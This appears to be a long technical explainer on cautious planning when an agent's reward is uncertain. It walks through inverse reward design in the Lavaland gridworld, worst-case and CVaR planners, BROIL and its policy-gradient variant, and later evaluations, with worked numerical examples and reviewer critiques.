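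A made-up case shows how this can send Rob into lava. Every run lasts eight steps, and the sample contains two candidates. In candidate 1, dirt is worth −1 and lava −20. In candidate 2, dirt is worth −30 and lava −5. Candidate 2 looks absurd, but if its values for grass and the target are also 29 lower than those of candidate 1, the two rank all the training routes in the same order and by the same margins. A run entirely on dirt is worth −8 under candidate 1 and −240 under candidate 2. A run with seven steps on dirt and one on lava is worth −27 and −215. The worst values are −240 for staying on dirt and −215 for crossing the lava, so the cautious planner crosses the lava.

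Relative to the all-dirt run, the lava run is worth −19 under candidate 1 and +25 under candidate 2. Its worst value is −19, compared with 0 for the dirt run, so Rob avoids the lava.

Filan asked in the interview why the constants would not cancel out. Hadfield-Menell conceded that they might well cancel for a planner that takes averages, but said the problem becomes acute when the planner is risk-averse. The remedy is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each candidate, so that the planner maximises minᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ). The choice of reference determines what Rob falls back on when the candidates disagree too much. Hadfield-Menell said the mathematics makes this choice unavoidable. A designer who wants the robot to act differently when it is unsure must specify what it should do then, because the robot cannot work that out for itself. The paper tries three reference points.

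The program shifts the features so that the cell where Rob starts is worth zero under every candidate reward function. Staying there scores zero, so he leaves only if some route scores above zero even under the worst candidate.

**The training feature counts.** This option sets the zero point at the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced on the training map, and Rob defaults to routes with a similar mix of terrain. Suppose nine in ten of his training steps were on dirt and one in ten on grass. A candidate with dirt at −1 and grass at −3 gives the average training step −1.2, so dirt is worth +0.2 relative to that average and grass −1.8. Adding 10 to both rewards, for dirt at +9 and grass at +7, raises the average to 8.8 and leaves the relative values unchanged. The thesis notes that this fallback resembles an earlier approach to imitation learning, in which the learner tries to match a demonstrator's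 feature counts against an adversary who picks the weights.

**The log normaliser.** This is the logarithm of the normalising constant in the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator:

cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)), with the sum running over all routes

A route's score is then the logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator with reward wᵢ would have taken it. The largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, so cᵢ is close to the value of the best available route, and the score is roughly the negative of what Rob would lose by taking his route if candidate i were right. In the two-action example, the worst scores are −1.3 for action 1 and −4.0 for action 2. Rob would lose at most about 1 by taking action 1 instead of the best action, but could lose 4 by taking action 2, so he picks action 1. With the training reference, he would have picked action 2 if that had been the training behaviour.

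### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD combined with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a family of grid maps on which Rob moves north, south, east or west. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The program that generates the maps is more likely to produce maps in which neighbouring cells match. It aims for 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass on the training map. On the test map it aims for 5 per cent lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before.

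The experiment had four conditions. In the two easier ones, the robot received clean indicators of each cell's terrain. In the two harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain, and it had no lava detector.

| Condition | What Rob perceives | Alice's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Separate indicators for dirt, grass, target and lava | Weights chosen at random |
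| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training and disagree about lava | Weights chosen at random |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | Linear formula fitted to 1,000 sampled cells of dirt, grass and target |
| Classifier features | 50 numbers per cell | Rewards attached to the output of a dirt, grass or target classifier |

In the harder conditions, the proxy is meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers compared a literal planner, which maximises the proxy as written, with a planner that runs IRD, using each of its two approximations to the normalising constant, and then plans for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which Rob entered at least one lava cell.

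The IRD planner entered lava less often than the literal planner in both of the easier conditions, and the result with raw observations was similar. With classifier features, every method did much worse. The paper reports these results in bar charts without printed values. The axis for the two easier conditions ends at 0.4, so even the literal planner avoided lava in most of those runs. On a map with this much lava, a robot that crossed ten random cells would hit lava about 40 per cent of the time, or less often if the lava lay in clumps.

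The made-up two-sensor example shows how this works in the reward-hacking condition. All four candidate reward functions gave a real target cell +10, but their values for a lava cell ranged from +10 down to −23. A literal planner that relies on sensor 2 heads for the lava or the target, whichever is closer. The worst-case planner compares the lowest values, +10 for the target and −23 for the lava, so it goes to the target, where the sensors agree.

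With raw observations, the disagreement has the same origin but is harder to see. Suppose each cell gives only three numbers, with dirt at (1, 0, 0), grass at (0, 1, 0) and lava at (0.5, 0.5, 2). Training constrains the first two weights considerably but not the third, because the third number was always zero. The reward for lava includes twice the third weight, so the candidates disagree about it, and the lowest of them puts lava far below dirt. If lava had measured (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead, every candidate would have put its reward between those of dirt and grass, and Rob would have crossed it. With fifty numbers per cell and only three familiar terrains, lava can easily differ in some direction that training did not constrain.

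The classifier has to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and a single cell labelled as the target can lead the literal planner into lava. If a map has ten lava cells and each has a one in ten chance of passing for the target, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the weaker result for IRD to a mismatch between the proxy and Rob's candidate rewards. The candidates are linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour they have to explain came from a reward based on the classifier's output, which isn't a linear function of those numbers. The program must find linear rewards that reproduce this behaviour and also work out how uncertain they are. Finding the rewards is much easier with raw observations.

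Rob avoided lava, a hazard nobody had told him about, more often than a robot that took its reward literally, and in the harder conditions he did so without a lava detector. It is less clear how much each part of the method contributed, because the experiment changed both the reward inference and the planner and included no robot that ran IRD and then planned for the average reward. Such a robot would have valued lava at its prior mean. With a bell-curve prior centred on zero, that value is higher than the value of terrain known to be slightly unpleasant, and Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a robot planning this way might still go right through the lava. It is a fair guess that most of the avoidance came from the cautious planner responding to the spread of the prior, and that IRD mainly kept Rob from avoiding dirt just as strongly.

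The measure also counts only lava entries, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often Rob reached the target or how much true reward he earned, though the routes it illustrates do end at the target. A planner that measures reward relative to the initial state is designed to stay there when it is unsure enough, and this would score as well as skilful avoidance.

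No person wrote any of the proxies. In the easier conditions the weights were random, so some of them presumably made the robot seek out grass. In the harder ones, the researchers fixed the intended rewards in advance. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the environments toy problems, adequate as illustrations, and wanted to see the method tested on a realistic task with a reward from a human. Another asked what the error bars in the results chart represented. The published caption still does not explain them, so it is hard to judge whether the smaller differences between bars are meaningful.

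### Why the cruder planner won

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared six planners on the side-effects and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland. The planners combined the two minimum rules with the three reference points. The choice of minimum rule mattered most, and planners using the per-step rule entered lava much less often than those using the whole-route rule. The training feature counts were the best reference point.

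The per-step rule wins even though it scores routes against a reward function that matches none of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the planner has only a limited sample of candidates from the posterior. The per-step rule works if the sample includes a candidate that penalizes lava heavily enough, one that does the same for grass, and so on, and these can all be different candidates, whereas the whole-route rule needs a single candidate that gets the worst case right for every terrain.

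The gap can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the program samples 50 candidate reward functions, and that each of three terrains independently has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible under each candidate. There is about a 98 per cent chance that each terrain is terrible under at least one candidate, but only about a 5 per cent chance that all three are terrible under the same candidate.

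The whole-route rule can miss even a single hazard if the sampler misjudges the reward of another terrain. Suppose one sampled candidate puts dirt at −1 and the unfamiliar terrain at +1, and another puts the terrain at −20 but, through sampling error, dirt at +4. The short route has four dirt steps and one unfamiliar step, so it is worth −3 under the first candidate and −4 under the second. The long route has eight dirt steps, so it is worth −8 and +32. The whole-route rule compares the worst totals, −4 and −8, and takes the short route, because the inflated value of dirt offsets most of the terrain's penalty. The per-step rule uses −1 for dirt and −20 for the terrain, scores the routes at −24 and −8, and takes the long one. Subtracting the long route's value under each candidate would also make the whole-route rule choose the long route here, so a good reference point and a per-step minimum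 partly fix the same problem.

If this explanation is right, the per-step minimum did better because its extra pessimism made up for a poor sample of the posterior, and a better sampler might remove the advantage. The comparison therefore does not show that the per-step minimum is the better way to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis and do not report testing it, which they could have done by drawing more candidates and checking whether the gap closed.

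The paper suggests that the training feature counts probably did best as a reference point because the test maps resemble the training maps so closely that Rob can usually find a route much like one he could have taken in training. This is plausible, since 95 per cent of the test map has the familiar mix. On a map where every route looked different from the training ones, the training feature counts would give Rob little guidance, and staying at the initial state might be the safer default. According to the paper, the right choice probably depends on the situation.

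The researchers searched for the best planner on two of the four conditions they later used in the main experiment, which tends to inflate the results on those two slightly. The raw-observation condition was not part of the search and gave a similar result, which is somewhat reassuring.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a later gridworld study, had a different result for the per-step minimum. On 12×12 maps, an agent learned its reward from a person's answers to queries and planned with a cautious reward for each cell. This was either the lowest reward over the sampled candidates or their average minus a multiple of their variance, a measure of their spread. The variance penalty did best. Both methods earned less reward than they might have while the agent was still very unsure.

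One possible reason is that the minimum tends to fall as the program draws more samples, while the variance stays about the same. If the weight on lava follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 10, the lowest of ten samples is about −15 on average, the lowest of a hundred about −25 and the lowest of a thousand about −32, but the variance is about 100 in each case. A programmer can therefore set the strength of a variance penalty without it changing with the number of samples.

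The variance penalty has its own fault, because it treats good surprises like bad ones. In the two-route example, nine candidates put the unfamiliar step at +1 and the tenth at −20, which gives a variance of 39.7. With a penalty of 0.2 times the variance, the short route scores −13.0 and Rob takes the long one. If the tenth candidate's value is +22 instead, the variance is still 39.7 and the short route scores −8.8. Rob still takes the long route, which scores −8, although every candidate now prefers the unfamiliar terrain to dirt. A worst-case planner would score the short route at −3 and take it.

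## How can an imitating agent balance average performance against its worst cases?

Imitation learning adopted worst-case planning about ten years before Lavaland, to find a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator whatever the true reward is. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* treated this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward weights under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turned the game into a single linear program, a method called LPAL.

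### An opponent who picks the weights

Let μᵢ(π) be how much of feature i the agent collects with policy π, and μᵢ(E) how much the demonstrator collects. LPAL finds the policy with the highest value of

minᵢ (μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(E))

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the opponent does the most damage by putting all the weight on the feature where the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator. This is why the formula takes a minimum over features. An agent that copies the demonstrator scores zero, so the best possible score is never below zero. If the best score is above zero, an agent that achieves it is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator by at least that much under any weights the opponent could pick.

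This guarantee depends on knowing which features are good. Suppose each step on dirt or grass adds −1 to that terrain's feature, so a higher value is always better. If the demonstrator takes eight dirt steps and two grass steps, an agent that takes six and one scores 2 higher on dirt and 1 higher on grass. The agent therefore does better by at least 1 however the demonstrator weighs the two terrains.

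An agent that does not know the signs faces a stronger opponent, who can pick any positive or negative weights whose sizes add up to at most one. Now the opponent can suppose that the demonstrator likes dirt, which makes the shorter route worse by 2. In general,

min over |w₁| + … + |wₖ| ≤ 1 of w · (μ(π) − μ(E)) = −maxᵢ |μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(E)|

The opponent finds the feature with the largest gap in either direction and gives it a weight of +1 or −1, whichever hurts the agent. The result is never above zero, and equals zero only if every gap is zero. The agent's best policy therefore matches the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, so it can no longer do better than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues derive this in an appendix to their 2020 paper. Syed and colleagues had already described the same relaxation in 2008, adding a negated copy of each feature so that non-negative weights cover every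 combination of signs.

Brown and colleagues object that the opponent ignores the evidence in the demonstration. If the demonstrator liked dirt as much as the opponent supposes, the demonstration was a poor choice. A Bayesian would therefore give that reward function a low probability, whereas LPAL treats it like any other.

Optimizing only the worst-case score can also sacrifice average performance. Syed and colleagues tested LPAL in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of three demonstrators was perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two. No policy can beat the fast driver on speed, so the opponent can always hold the agent's score at zero by putting all the weight on speed. Any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other two features also scores zero, and the linear program may return any of them. Over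 10,000 randomly drawn weightings, the fast driver's policy was worth 8.25 on average and LPAL's 8.84, while an older iterative algorithm with the same guarantee reached 9.83. The ranking was the same for the other two demonstrators. Syed and colleagues describe the weakness as a failure to break ties well, which even a small weight on average performance would fix.

### The worst few per cent

An agent with a posterior over reward functions can plan for something between the average reward and the worst one imaginable. It has to choose how much of the bad end of the distribution to count.

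Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest number that a policy's value reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. In the two-route example, the short route is worth −3 under nine of the ten candidates and −24 under the tenth, while the long route is worth −8 under all ten. At α = 0.8, the short route's VaR is −3, so a planner that maximises VaR takes it. The VaR would still be −3 if the short route were worth −1,000,000 under the tenth candidate.

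VaR is also hard to optimise. With 100 equally likely candidates and α = 0.9, a policy's VaR is its eleventh-lowest value, so the planner can ignore any ten candidates. If those ten were fixed, the planner would face an ordinary worst-case problem over the other 90. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten candidates out of 100, and the best choice depends on the policy. Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) cites that result as the reason for using an approximate method.

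VaR can also penalise hedging. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidate reward functions and α = 0.9. One policy is worth −10 under the first candidate, another is worth −10 under the second, and each is worth 0 under the rest, so both have a VaR of 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them averages −5 under each of those two candidates. Its VaR drops to −5, even though its worst average across the candidates has improved from −10 to −5.

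CVaR is the average value over the worst 1−α share of outcomes. In the coin-toss case, the CVaR is −10 for each policy and −5 for the mixture, so maximising CVaR leads to hedging. For the short route at α = 0.8, the worst fifth of the candidates is one at −24 and one at −3, so the CVaR is −13.5. The long route's CVaR is −8, so a planner that maximises CVaR takes that route.

Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of the outcomes at or below VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not for a list of sampled candidates. All ten candidates value the short route at −3 or lower, so this definition would average all of them and return −5.1, the ordinary mean. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, published a formula for financial portfolios that avoids the problem. In terms of rewards, where higher is better, it is

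CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

Here X is the policy's value under a random candidate, σ is a trial threshold, and (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of σ, or zero if it doesn't. For the short route at α = 0.8, dividing the average shortfall by 0.2 multiplies it by 5.

| Threshold σ | Average shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0 | −24 |
| −8 | 1.6 | −16 |
| −3 | 2.1 | −13.5 |
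| 0 | 5.1 | −25.5 |

Raising σ by 1 adds 1 to the result, but it also increases the shortfall of every candidate below σ. The gain outweighs the loss until the candidates below σ make up a fifth of the total probability. Here that happens at σ = −3, which is the VaR. A single maximisation therefore yields both the VaR and the CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev emphasise for portfolios. The CVaR is never higher than the VaR, so a policy with a good CVaR also has a good VaR.

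### Two dials

An agent that looks only at CVaR can be absurdly timid. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL (the initials of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*), maximises a blend:

λ × average value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1 the agent is the risk-neutral planner of Ramachandran and Amir, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. The user sets both λ and α, and the two interact. In the two-route example, Rob's choice of route depends on them as follows.

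| α | CVaR of the short route | Rob takes the short route if λ is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 | anything |
| 0.6 | −8.25 | above 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −13.5 | above 0.65 |
| 0.9 or more | −24 | above 0.85 |

The 0.65 comes from solving −5.1λ − 13.5(1 − λ) = −8 for λ. Below α = 0.58, even a planner that considers only CVaR takes the short route, because the worst share then includes enough of the nine favourable candidates to offset the tenth.

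CVaR avoids two faults of the gridworld planners. Unlike the minimum, it does not keep falling as the program draws more candidates. For a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 10, CVaR at α = 0.9 is about −17.5, whether the program draws a hundred candidates or a million. CVaR also doesn't penalize a route for unexpectedly high rewards, as the variance penalty does. If the tenth candidate gave the unfamiliar step a reward of +22 instead of −20, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.8 would be −3, and Rob would take that route.

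### The linear program

BROIL uses a linear program to find the best blend of average and worst-case performance. LPAL also uses a linear program, but for a different objective. Both optimize how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of optimizing the policy directly.

Let u(s, a) be the average number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by the factor γ per step. These numbers are called occupancies. An agent cannot have just any occupancies, because it has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state s,

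Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′

The left side is the time the agent spends in s. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Syed and colleagues give a short proof that any non-negative numbers satisfying these equations belong to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ u(s, a′). Choosing occupancies is therefore the same as choosing a policy. This helps because a policy's value under candidate reward rᵢ is the sum of rᵢ(s, a) × u(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u.

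Call that value ψᵢ, let pᵢ be the probability of candidate i, and introduce a variable zᵢ for its shortfall below σ. The program is then

maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) (σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α))

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0, u(s, a) ≥ 0 and the equations above

The solver chooses u, σ and every zᵢ together. Since a larger zᵢ lowers the total, the solver sets each one to the smallest value allowed, which is the shortfall in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If α is so close to 1 that the tail is smaller than every candidate's probability, raising σ above the lowest ψᵢ adds no more to the total than the resulting shortfall subtracts. Setting σ to the lowest ψᵢ is then optimal, and the program becomes the whole-route worst-case planner.

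In their appendix, Brown and colleagues write the program in standard form with a plus sign before the tail term, where the derivation requires a minus. With the plus sign, raising the zᵢ would increase the total without limit, so the program would have no finite solution. That version cannot have produced the published results, so the sign is presumably a misprint. Their version of LPAL has a similar error in its constraints, which as printed force every feature gap to be the same number. This makes no difference in their gridworld test if the agent can match the demonstrator's counts exactly, because the demonstrator never entered a red cell and the agent can't enter one fewer than zero times.

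### Absolute return and baseline regret

The value ψᵢ depends on the objective. Under the absolute-return objective, which Brown and colleagues call the robust objective, ψᵢ is the policy's value under candidate i. Under the baseline-regret objective, it is that value minus the demonstrator's value under the same candidate, so higher baseline regret is better, despite the name. This objective remedies the zero-point problem that the Lavaland planners ran into by using the demonstration as the reference point.

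At λ = 1, the choice of objective makes no difference, because the planner maximizes only the average, and subtracting a baseline shifts every policy's average by the same amount. The choice can matter a great deal in the tail, because the subtraction changes which candidate reward functions count as bad cases.

The agent usually has a few demonstrations rather than the demonstrator's full policy, so BROIL estimates the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging over the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues criticise LPAL for needing a very accurate estimate of these counts. Their baseline-regret objective uses the same estimate, but an error in it only shifts the baseline for each candidate reward function, whereas LPAL uses the estimate as the agent's target.

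Other researchers had already combined imitation learning with risk measures, but their agents copy the demonstrator's caution. BROIL's caution comes from the spread of the posterior over reward functions, and Brown and colleagues point out that its policy could therefore be safer than the demonstrations.

### Old machines

The first of Brown and colleagues' two experiments has no demonstrator. A factory's machines age through four states, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. The prior over the cost of replacing parts is a bell curve. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but its prior has a long tail of very high costs, which grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these priors and set α = 0.99, so CVaR was the average over the 20 worst.

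At λ = 1, the agent never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, it starts to replace them sometimes. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Randomising helps for the same reason as the coin toss between two policies above. A small loss in average value gave a large gain in CVaR.

The experiment shows that the linear program responds to a long tail as intended. But Brown and colleagues put the tail in the prior by hand, on the dangerous action, so the agent learned nothing about the hazard beyond what the prior already contained.

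### Red cells and white cells

The second experiment tests the whole process, from demonstration to cautious policy. The agent moves across a small grid of red and white cells towards an exit in the bottom right corner, without knowing the reward for either colour. A single demonstration keeps to white cells and leaves by the exit. This suggests some preference for white over red, but doesn't show what to do from the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 candidate reward functions by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and set α = 0.95, so the tail contained 100 of them.

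The risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut through red. With the baseline-regret objective, the agent avoids red entirely at λ = 0 and becomes more willing to take a shortcut as λ rises. Surprisingly, with the absolute-return objective, the agent still crosses a red cell on the far right at λ = 0, the method's most cautious setting.

A made-up example with two candidate reward functions shows why. Candidate A assigns a penalty of 0.1 to each white cell and 0.99 to each red cell, while candidate B assigns 0.7 to white and 0.71 to red. The shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell. The detour and the demonstrator's route each cross five white cells.

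| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −1.19 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| Detour | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Shortcut, minus the demonstrator's value | −0.69 | +1.39 | −0.69 |
| Detour, minus the demonstrator's value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent judged on its absolute performance does worst if white cells turn out to carry a large penalty, so its best protection is a short route. The demonstrator also incurred the white-cell penalty, so an agent judged relative to the demonstrator does worst if red cells turn out to be much worse than white ones. Brown and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their results.

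A planner that compares values across candidate reward functions is also sensitive to their scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten does not change which policy is best under it, so the demonstration provides little information about scale, and Brown and colleagues scale every set of weights to length one. If candidate A's penalties were ten times as large, the shortcut would be worth −11.9 under it and the detour −5, and the absolute-return agent would take the detour. Scaling to length one also means that no cell can have a penalty above 1, so a candidate under which red is a catastrophe looks no worse in absolute terms than one under which red is a nuisance and white has no penalty.

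The absolute-return agent also departs from the demonstration in one state. The published paper attributes this to the inference, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and reports that the agent copies every action if the inference assumes a more competent demonstrator. A reviewer had guessed instead that the planner was indifferent between two actions in that state.

Both versions of BROIL had clearly better values across the 2,000 candidates than the two comparison methods, and the baseline-regret version beat both methods on average value and on CVaR. The LPAL agent avoided red, but LPAL aims to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, so the agent often wandered instead of leaving. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also matches feature counts but ignores risk, and its agent sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit.

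Brown and colleagues chose to score the policies on the whole posterior rather than on a single reward treated as the true one. One reviewer praised this as fair, since it does not favour a method that happens to suit the chosen reward. But BROIL had optimised against that same posterior, and the other two methods never used it. The result therefore confirms that the program maximises its objective, but it cannot show whether the extra caution would have helped a real demonstrator with preferences about red.

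### Speed, and what the reviewers doubted

BROIL's program is fast to solve for its size, taking a standard solver on a laptop about 119 seconds on average for a grid of 60 by 60 cells, or 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues contrast this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a similar grid, but that method solved a different problem, in which the reward was known and the risk came from chance outcomes.

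The 119 seconds do not include the time for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which solves a planning problem for every reward function it considers. The sampler in the gridworld experiment discarded its first 500 draws and thinned the rest by a factor of five. If it kept one draw in five, as thinning usually means, it had to solve about 10,500 planning problems to produce 2,000 candidates.

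All four reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues wanted larger experiments or a clearer account of the method's limits. One pointed out that slow inference did not rule out larger experiments, because the researchers could have tested the planner on a large problem with a hand-written distribution over rewards. Another noted that the program needs a variable for every combination of state and action, so it becomes huge in large problems, and asked about rewards that are not linear in known features. The policy-gradient version of BROIL, covered in the next section, is partly an answer to this objection.

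Two reviewers asked what happens if the prior or the posterior is wrong, and one of them was not convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust caution. A fourth asked how sampling errors affect the final policy. The paper tests neither question experimentally, but simple arithmetic gives some idea of the sampling problem. If the exact posterior gives a catastrophic reward function a probability of one in a thousand, 2,000 independent samples include it twice on average, and about 14 per cent of the time they miss it entirely. At α = 0.99, the tail contains 20 samples, so the weight the planner gives the catastrophe depends on whether it makes up none, two or perhaps four of them. The paper uses samples from a Markov chain, which are even less reliable because they resemble their neighbours.

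### A test against the true reward

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing in 2020. They optimised policies for CVaR over a posterior, then measured the true reward those policies earned.

Bajgar and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the computation needed for inference. Their method, QVIRL, infers a distribution over Q-values, which give the long-run value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best next action. QVIRL therefore does not plan inside the inference loop. It also works with neural networks, and they trained it on two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian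 method of this kind had done.

The researchers tested cautious planning only on small grids. They generated 100 random 8×8 worlds and drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution. The agent saw five demonstrations of at most five steps, so it had evidence from at most 25 of the 64 cells. For each of three posteriors, the researchers computed one policy for the posterior mean and another for CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of rewards (α = 0.9 in the terms used here). The posteriors came from ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact answer; QVIRL, which approximates it; and AVRIL, an older approximation that was badly overconfident. AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contained only 52 per cent of the true rewards, while QVIRL's contained 90 per cent.

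| Posterior | Policy optimised for | True reward | Average over the posterior | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

A random policy scores 0, and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every row.

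With the near-exact posterior, caution helped very little. The CVaR improved by about 2 points, less than the standard error, while average value fell by about 4. The true reward barely changed. With QVIRL's posterior, the cautious policy did less than a point better in the tail, while its average value fell by about 17 and its true reward by about 4. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its mean. Caution made a large difference only with the worst posterior, where it turned a policy that was worse than random into a mediocre one.

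There may have been little reason for caution in these worlds. The rewards came from a bell curve of moderate width, so no cell was catastrophic. The prior was also the distribution that generated the worlds, which is the best case for a planner that relies on the average. Neither condition holds when a robot encounters lava that its designer forgot about.

Another example in their appendix is closer to that case. The agent knows every reward on a small grid except one cell's, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. A single demonstration is consistent with both crossing the cell and going round it. An agent that plans with the posterior mean crosses the cell, because it values that move at 8.0 and the move round at 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round. This method penalizes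 each cell's reward separately rather than using CVaR over whole policies. The change of route is what one would expect from the arithmetic of the two routes, although here the program inferred the posterior itself.

### Tails of other distributions

CVaR is now common in machine learning, but papers may use it to guard against quite different risks. In BROIL, the value ψᵢ under each candidate reward is already an average over chance outcomes. If a policy crashes on one run in twenty under every candidate reward, those crashes therefore don't form a tail in BROIL's CVaR.

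*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over transition probabilities. Its algorithm samples possible dynamics, estimates the loss under each, and adjusts the policy according to the worst of them, while the goal stays fixed. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) concerns a language model trained against a learned reward model. Risk-averse training of this kind maximises the average reward of the lowest-scoring share of the model's sampled responses. All the scores come from one reward model, so errors in that model can affect every score.

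Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026, first released in 2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use terms closest to BROIL's. They infer a distribution over rewards from demonstrations and train a policy to optimize that distribution's CVaR. But they assume that the reward itself is random, so the same action in the same state can give a different reward each time. One of their examples is dopamine, which varies from trial to trial in animals doing the same thing. They contrast this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is fixed and the learner is unsure of it. They fit the distribution with a prior and an approximate posterior, but draw a new reward from it at each step of a simulated run.

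The difference grows with the number of cells crossed. Suppose Rob has to cross ten cells of the unfamiliar terrain, each worth −20 with probability 0.1 and +1 otherwise. If each cell's reward is drawn independently, good and bad cells partly cancel, and the worst 5 per cent of crossings average about −59. If all ten cells share one unknown reward, the crossing is worth either +10 or −200, and the worst 5 per cent average −200. The mean is −11 in both cases. Independent draws suit a signal that fluctuates, such as dopamine, but not Alice's opinion of the terrain.

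## What happened when these methods controlled simulated robots?

BROIL's linear program needs a variable for every combination of state and action, and the exact transition probabilities. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states can't be listed, and its designers may have no accurate model of how it moves. PG-BROIL (Javed et al., 2021) keeps BROIL's objective, a blend of average value and CVaR, but finds the policy by trial and error in a simulator.

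### One set of runs, many scores

"PG" stands for policy gradient, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods. The policy is usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities for the available actions. The program runs the policy, finds which actions led to more reward than the policy normally earns from the same state, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. The difference between the two rewards is the action's advantage.

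An ordinary policy-gradient method computes advantages under one reward function. PG-BROIL starts from a list of candidate rewards with their probabilities and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the runs.
2. Score the recorded runs under every candidate, which gives an estimated value vᵢ of the policy under candidate i.
3. Find σ, the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.
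4. Adjust the network with a combined advantage that gives extra weight to candidates whose vᵢ is no higher than σ.

Scoring the same runs under 20 candidates takes more arithmetic than scoring them under one, but no extra runs, and the runs are usually the slow part. Finding σ is also cheap. A graph of the formula's result against σ consists of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so its highest point is at one of them, and the program can try each in turn. The combined advantage of an action is

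Σ pᵢ Aᵢ (λ + kᵢ (1 − λ) / (1 − α))

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, Aᵢ is the action's advantage under it, and kᵢ is 1 if vᵢ ≤ σ and 0 otherwise. At λ = 1 this is simply the advantage under the mean reward. At λ = 0 only the candidates that the current policy serves badly have any influence.

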